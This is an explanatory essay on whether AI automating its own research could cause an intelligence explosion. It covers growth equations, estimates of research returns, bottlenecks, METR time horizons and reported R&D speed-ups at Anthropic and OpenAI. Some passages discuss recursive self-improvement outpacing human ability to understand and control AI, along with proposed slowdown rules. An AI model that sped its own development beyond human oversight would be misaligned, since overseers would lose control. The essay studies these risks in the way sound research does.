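AI may make the incentive problem worse. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63 percent. AI may not have caused the extra success, since ambitious scientists may be the first to try new tools. Even so, as long as universities reward papers and citations, scientists have a reason to use AI wherever it produces them fastest,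 which is probably in established subjects with plenty of data.

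## What growth models say about AI outrunning harder research

Economists use a short equation to compare how fast research effort is growing with how fast discoveries are getting harder. The equation also shows what happens if AI doesn't help and the number of researchers starts to fall.

### The growth equation

Let A be the level of technology, S the research effort and g the yearly growth rate of A. Then

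g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where α is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make it only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 3, each doubling of technology multiplies by eight the effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate. With β at 0, ideas never get harder to find, which is what Romer's model assumes.

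Growth is steady only if S^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so that their ratio stays constant. If S grows at rate n, then S^λ grows at rate λn, while A^β grows at rate βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year. If effort stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

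### A shrinking population

The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, and in many rich countries the population is set to shrink. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, but *The End of Economic Growth?* (Charles Jones, 2022) cites United Nations figures of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy.

Jones simplifies the equation by letting the whole population stand for S, as if everyone had some chance of coming up with an idea. If the population falls at a steady rate η, technology no longer grows without limit. It approaches a ceiling, which is higher than today's level by a factor of

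(1 + βg / λη)^(1/β)

where g is today's growth rate. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, technology is growing by 1 percent a year and the population is falling by 1 percent a year. The factor is then the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Living standards would end up 59 percent higher than they are now and never rise further, and about half of that gain would come in the first fifty years. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, the final gain is about 90 percent. Even in Romer's model, living standards stop rising once they are 170 percent higher.

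Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. In another version of his model, people choose how many children to have, and a society that delays good policy too long can get stuck on this path even if it later adopts the best policy available.

In all these calculations only people have ideas. If AI systems can do research too, research effort can grow while the population shrinks.

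### When AI does the research

The simplest case is AI software. Suppose AI systems can do all of the research that improves them, and the company running them has a fixed stock of chips. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A in the growth equation gives

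g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. When λ is 1, r is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, β is 0.83, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With r at 0.7, β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one year.

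| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 0.63 years | 0.35 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 years | 3.3 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |

At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings fit into about nine years. Growth economists call this a singularity. Real software would hit some physical limit first, and the equation would no longer apply.

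Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that full automation alone would not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. In the equation, r must also be above 1.

Even if r is below 1, the arrival of automated researchers could cause a burst of progress. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one such company's chips could do the work of millions of top researchers.

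Suppose research effort jumps only tenfold, λ is 1, and software efficiency was tripling every year beforehand. At r = 0.7, progress would start ten times as fast, then slow to its old pace after about two years. By then, efficiency would have risen 215-fold, which would otherwise have taken nearly five years. At r = 1.2, the same jump would lead to a singularity in under seven months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore models the initial jump separately from r. It also includes the distance between today's software and the best possible software, which determines when the process has to stop.

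Without an initial jump, acceleration could be hard to notice. At r = 1.2 the second doubling is only 11 percent shorter than the first, and the usual errors in measuring AI progress could easily hide that difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. It can pass 1 before anyone sees acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more chips.

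### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, rearranging g = λn/β gives r = g/n, so researchers can estimate r by dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the effort put into it. Bloom and colleagues found a β of roughly 3 for the American economy, which implies an r of about 0.3, and a β of 0.2 for chips, which implies an r of about 5.

AI software seems to lie in between. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put r above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

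Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so that reaching a given level of capability takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. They estimate that research effort, including staff and the chips used for experiments, has also tripled every year. But they cite other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year (for the first stage of training only, at the largest scales) to tenfold a year (for the whole process). Dividing these by the same growth in effort gives values of r both below and above 1.

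| Technology | Source of the estimate | r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | Bloom and colleagues | 5 |
| Three areas of AI research | Ho and Whitfill | 1.2–1.9 |
| AI algorithms, efficiency tripling yearly | Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 |
| The same, with efficiency growing 2.5-fold | Calculated from their figures | 0.8 |
| The same, with efficiency growing tenfold | Calculated from their figures | 2.1 |

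The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both rely heavily on the same 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors. Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of researchers. If companies increased computing power for experiments faster than staff, effort grew faster than this measure shows, and r is lower than they estimate.

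Another problem is that researchers calculate algorithmic progress as a remainder, much as economists calculate TFP, crediting algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in computing power doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors which found that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. Some of the best new methods may therefore be useful only to companies that keep adding chips. In an extreme case, better algorithms wouldn't help a company until it had bought enough hardware to use them, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress.

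Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation of the same finding. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. That estimate is sensitive to the starting conditions. With λ = 1, no initial jump and efficiency that at first triples every year, a tenfold speed-up takes about 1.7 years at r = 1.9 but nearly five years at r = 1.2.

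### How reinvested output changes the threshold

So far we have assumed that the stock of hardware is fixed. In a real economy, better technology raises output, and people spend some of the extra output on more machines and research. Growth can then accelerate even when r is below 1.

Suppose machines account for a third of production, workers for the rest, and the number of workers is constant. Technology improves by 1 percent, which raises output by 1 percent. If people always invest the same share of output, the stock of machines eventually grows by 1 percent, which raises output by another third of a percent. This pays for still more machines, and the total rise in output settles at 1.5 percent. Research budgets also rise by 1.5 percent. With r at 0.3, technology then improves by 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45 percent. That is less than the original 1 percent, so each round of improvement is smaller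 than the last.

Now suppose AI lets machines account for 80 percent of production. The same 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 5 percent, because each round of investment adds 80 percent as much output as the one before. Research budgets also rise by 5 percent, so technology improves by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percent. That is more than the original 1 percent, so growth accelerates even though r is still 0.3. In general, growth accelerates when r and the share of production done by machines add up to more than 1.

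Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether the world economy could grow about ten times as fast if AI could replace human labour almost everywhere. Their main reason for thinking it could is that companies would then be able to build workers as they build machines, so the machine share would be close to 1 and almost any positive r would be enough. They judge such growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical production would limit growth.

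These loops can matter even if AI automates only part of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one sector helps research in others. Better software makes it easier to design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the result depends on past trends continuing at speeds no economy has reached.

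Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are rough judgements, but their order makes sense. The high r for chips suggests that automated chip research would meet only mild diminishing returns, and a factory that can build more factories doesn't need new ideas. But the likelier loops are also slower, because a chip plant takes years to build, while a company can put better software to work almost immediately.

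Cunningham and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to a single company. An AI company that improves its product earns more, then spends the money on more chips and improves the product again. This is already happening, but it is weak evidence about growth in the wider economy, because one company can buy more chips without affecting their price, but the price would rise if all companies bought more.

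### Weak links

The best-known economic objection to these models is that the slowest steps in a process limit its overall speed. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If two kinds of work are both essential and neither can easily replace the other, automating one leaves the other as the limit. Growth then depends on the essential work that is hardest to improve, however good machines become at the rest.

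Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and use American data to estimate how much they matter. On individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Economies therefore gain from automation mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

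Charles Jones illustrates the effect of weak links with software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If the country suddenly had an infinite amount of software but everything else stayed the same, it would be only about 2 percent richer, because people would still need houses, meals and medical care. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he makes a similar point about research, where computers invert matrices extremely fast but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the dangers of AI may arrive sooner than the benefits, because damaging a single link can break the whole chain.

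Growth forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti calculate that AI will make output 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion may become visible only after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in another of their scenarios, where all machines improve as fast as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. The paper argues that this is still too low and predicts at least 30 percent, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

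These figures all come from people who accept that weak links exist. They disagree about how quickly AI will turn slow human tasks into fast machine tasks. Past automation is a poor guide to how fast this will happen if AI can take over many kinds of work at once. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

### If experiments can't go faster

Weak links matter in AI research too, because researchers have to test improvements as well as think of them. Suppose experiments take up 30 percent of research time and can't be made faster, while thinking and writing code take up the other 70 percent. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, research takes 37 percent as long as before (30 + 7), so it is 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did both instantly, research would still take 30 percent as long, so it could be at most 3.3 times as fast.

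Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and could keep making them faster. If AI researchers halved the time experiments take by designing them better or stopping hopeless ones early, the limit would double from 3.3 to 6.7, and halving the time again would double the limit again. So such a bottleneck ends acceleration only if AI stops finding ways to shrink it.

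Whether AI can do so depends partly on how large experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, because a company with a fixed number of chips could then run fewer and fewer of them. Experiments might not have to grow that much, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got inconclusive results when they tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing computing power. Experiments are a large part of the work. By one estimate, only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to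 experiments.

Training is another slow step. A large training run can take three months or more, and nobody can fully test the new model before it ends. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training more efficiently, but it is unclear by how much. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on this.

Data could also run short. After 2028, text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research may be similar, since an AI system can change code and quickly see whether training runs faster. In biology, the test may involve growing cells, so an acceleration might be limited to subjects where a computer can check the answers.

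Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. First, AI might improve only some of a system's algorithms. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them infinitely efficient, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Second, some algorithms are already close to their limit. Code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In either case, progress would eventually slow down even if r had been above 1 at the start.

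They also consider a continuing but narrow acceleration, in which AI systems keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work most businesses pay for. Software would then improve explosively while the economy grew much as before. Jones's example of infinite software shows how little that could raise output, at least until AI learned to do other kinds of work.

### Limits on working in parallel

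All these models assume that more researchers always help. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, whether there were a thousand to begin with or a billion. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because each round of improvements has to be built and tested before the next can begin.

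Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, since engineers could test many changes on it at once. So would software that coordinates a large group of AI agents. There are three possible outcomes:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result stands, and r decides whether progress explodes.
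- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion from software alone, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than difficulty coordinating them, so historical data contain little information about the limit he describes. He still expects automation to speed up research greatly. AI researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, and they may also become better at research, not just more numerous. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and he notes that a hundred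 Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

Researchers could test his argument by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. If a thousand agents achieved little more than a hundred, the limit would already matter. If better coordination software then helped the thousand achieve much more, the result would show how quickly the limit can rise.

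### Whether the loop sustains itself today

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. People still do much of it, and Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the feedback from partial automation is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more staff or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort then has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

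To estimate how much each point raises research effort, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though it seems to be getting stronger.

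The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they say. It is the staff's own estimate, and even if engineers work four times as fast, the company's research as a whole doesn't speed up fourfold if experiments take as long as before. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year. If recent models have helped much more than earlier ones, the latest figure could be higher than that.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that r is 1. If r is 1.2, the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range, 4.5 points would have to raise research effort by 78 percent for the feedback to reach the threshold, well above the estimated rise of about 50 percent. But if r is 1.9, a rise of 44 percent is enough, so the estimated rise would put the feedback just above the threshold. The finding is therefore less certain than it appears from the gap between 9 and 15 percent.

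METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, who work there. They call the calculation a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Better data could narrow the range, but AI companies hold most of it. The most useful figures would show how each company divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say how large that share had become, so outsiders can't tell whether AI now does a large part of the company's research or still a small part.

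## Measured progress in AI capability and in automating AI research

Whether AI can speed up its own development depends on how quickly AI systems are improving and how much of the research they already do. Outsiders can measure the improvement by testing the systems, but they depend mostly on what AI companies choose to publish to learn how much of the research AI does.

### How METR's time horizon works

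The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and is used as a proxy for difficulty. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

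METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the current method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check whether an attempt has succeeded. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success, P, from the human time t:

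P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

Here b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and a sets the overall level. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which P is 0.5, or 2^(a/b). If t is in minutes, a is 4 and b is 0.5, the horizon is 2^8, or 256 minutes. The 80 percent horizon on the same curve is only about 37 minutes. Real systems show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes.

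A 50 percent chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR times people who know nothing about the project beforehand, so it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced member of staff would often be much quicker, so a system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that person does in a day.

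### How fast the horizon is growing

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and published new estimates. The table shows some of these estimates with METR's uncertainty ranges.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
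| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, a year of growth would bring the horizon to about 19 hours at the 196-day rate and about 92 hours at the 89-day rate.

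The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. The old tasks gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend between them steeper. By mid-2026 Anthropic was using a doubling time of about four months, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

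On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models, including those in the table, by up to 20 percent. This hardly changes the trend, because a 20 percent fall is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans, which rest on few attempts and ignore people who failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

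*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI systems, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This casts some doubt on the 89-day figure, because the systems of early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes. But the easier early gains can't explain all the recent growth, because the horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which had horizons above 30 minutes.

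### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which an AI system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of these and used estimates for the rest. When a system passes nearly every task, the result depends on a handful of long ones. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

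Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and more if anyone failed. If horizons keep doubling every four months, within a year or so even those tasks would be too short to measure what systems can do.

### The Epoch index and a saturated benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that Cunningham and his co-authors used, avoids some of these problems. It estimates both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI system, so Epoch AI can compare systems that were given different tests. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, then to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The increase averaged about 9 points a year over the first 21 months and about 14 points a year over the next 21.

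In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's recent data. But Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in other areas.

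METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares software tasks with other kinds, including self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary screen and mouse. Time horizons grew exponentially at similar rates across domains, but their lengths differed greatly, so a system can be years behind in one kind of work while improving at much the same rate.

A single test stops measuring progress once systems score close to the maximum. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using its code and data. According to Outlook Business, the best systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 and were close to the maximum 15 months later. This is a gain for research, because getting someone else's code to run can take days. The scores show that the systems have mastered this task, but not how far their abilities extend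 beyond it or whether they could have designed the study.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic published the most widely quoted figures on AI's role in AI research in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the share before February 2025 as "low single-digits". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

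An eightfold rise in code output doesn't imply an eightfold rise in research. Thomas Kwa of METR treated engineers' other work as a bottleneck. If that work had taken half their time and couldn't be sped up, even instant coding could only double their output. Since code output rose eightfold, either Claude has also sped up much of the other work, or engineers now produce code that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand. For example, they might test many more ideas, of which a smaller share are good.

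In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to actual research. It reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own role could affect all of these figures.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives more modest figures for agents working alone. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. In October, they succeeded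 at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI's researchers value these agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, up 62 percent in a month. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Neither figure measures research progress, but researchers probably wouldn't offer scarce computing power for a tool that didn't help them.

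Self-reports of productivity are much less reliable. In October, staff at Anthropic estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered quickly. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains. AI companies also have an interest in reporting large gains, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published many of these figures.

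### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

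METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. Eighty percent of the 0.9-fold increase is about 0.7, so on these figures AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

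Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version stated this with less certainty. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its September system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had thus not claimed a sustained doubling caused by AI, and METR's central figures don't quite show one either. However, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

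Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

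There are other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of this period. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

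### From faster research to an intelligence explosion

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets out the argument from these trends. AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, which suit them well. As companies give them more of this work, the feedback loop that Good described begins. With enough computing power, the trend leads to a system that can design and develop its successor by itself, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and doesn't consider this outcome inevitable. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company thinks AI will most likely keep speeding up engineering while people stay in control of research.

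Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest advances in AI today. By comparison, Chan and colleagues think one company's chips could do the work of millions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

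In a second essay, on 30 November, he acknowledged that AI can't yet build its successor without people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes his proposed law, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety research. A rule like this would limit how often the cycle could repeat, however capable the models became.

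The measurements support the early steps of the argument much better than the last one. AI systems are completing longer tasks, and Anthropic's research seems to have sped up. But an explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, and a company could work twice as fast because of AI without that happening. Continued acceleration depends on the returns to research, r, and Cunningham and his co-authors found that the feedback was probably still too weak to sustain it.

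METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic named the supply of chips and electricity as a possible limit. Some human work may also be hard to automate. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But predictions about what is hard to automate can be wrong. Designing algorithms seemed fairly safe until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

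### Naam's comparison with real research tasks

Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He estimates from the companies' internal figures that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Task lengths extrapolated from the Epoch index were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure.

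Part of this gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might need only a tenth as long as the people METR hires. Adjusting for that would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold, and the remainder could easily be because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work were doubling every four months, it would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months. Naam therefore puts more weight on his finding that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

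OpenAI's published success rates suggest that this depends on the standard of reliability. A curve like METR's, fitted to the rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80 percent horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points and the 80 percent horizons are far below the length of the shortest task. But they show how agents could be improving quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

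Agents' success rates at work also depend on which tasks people give them. If researchers give better agents harder tasks, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability, even among tasks of the same length.

### Reliability and judgement

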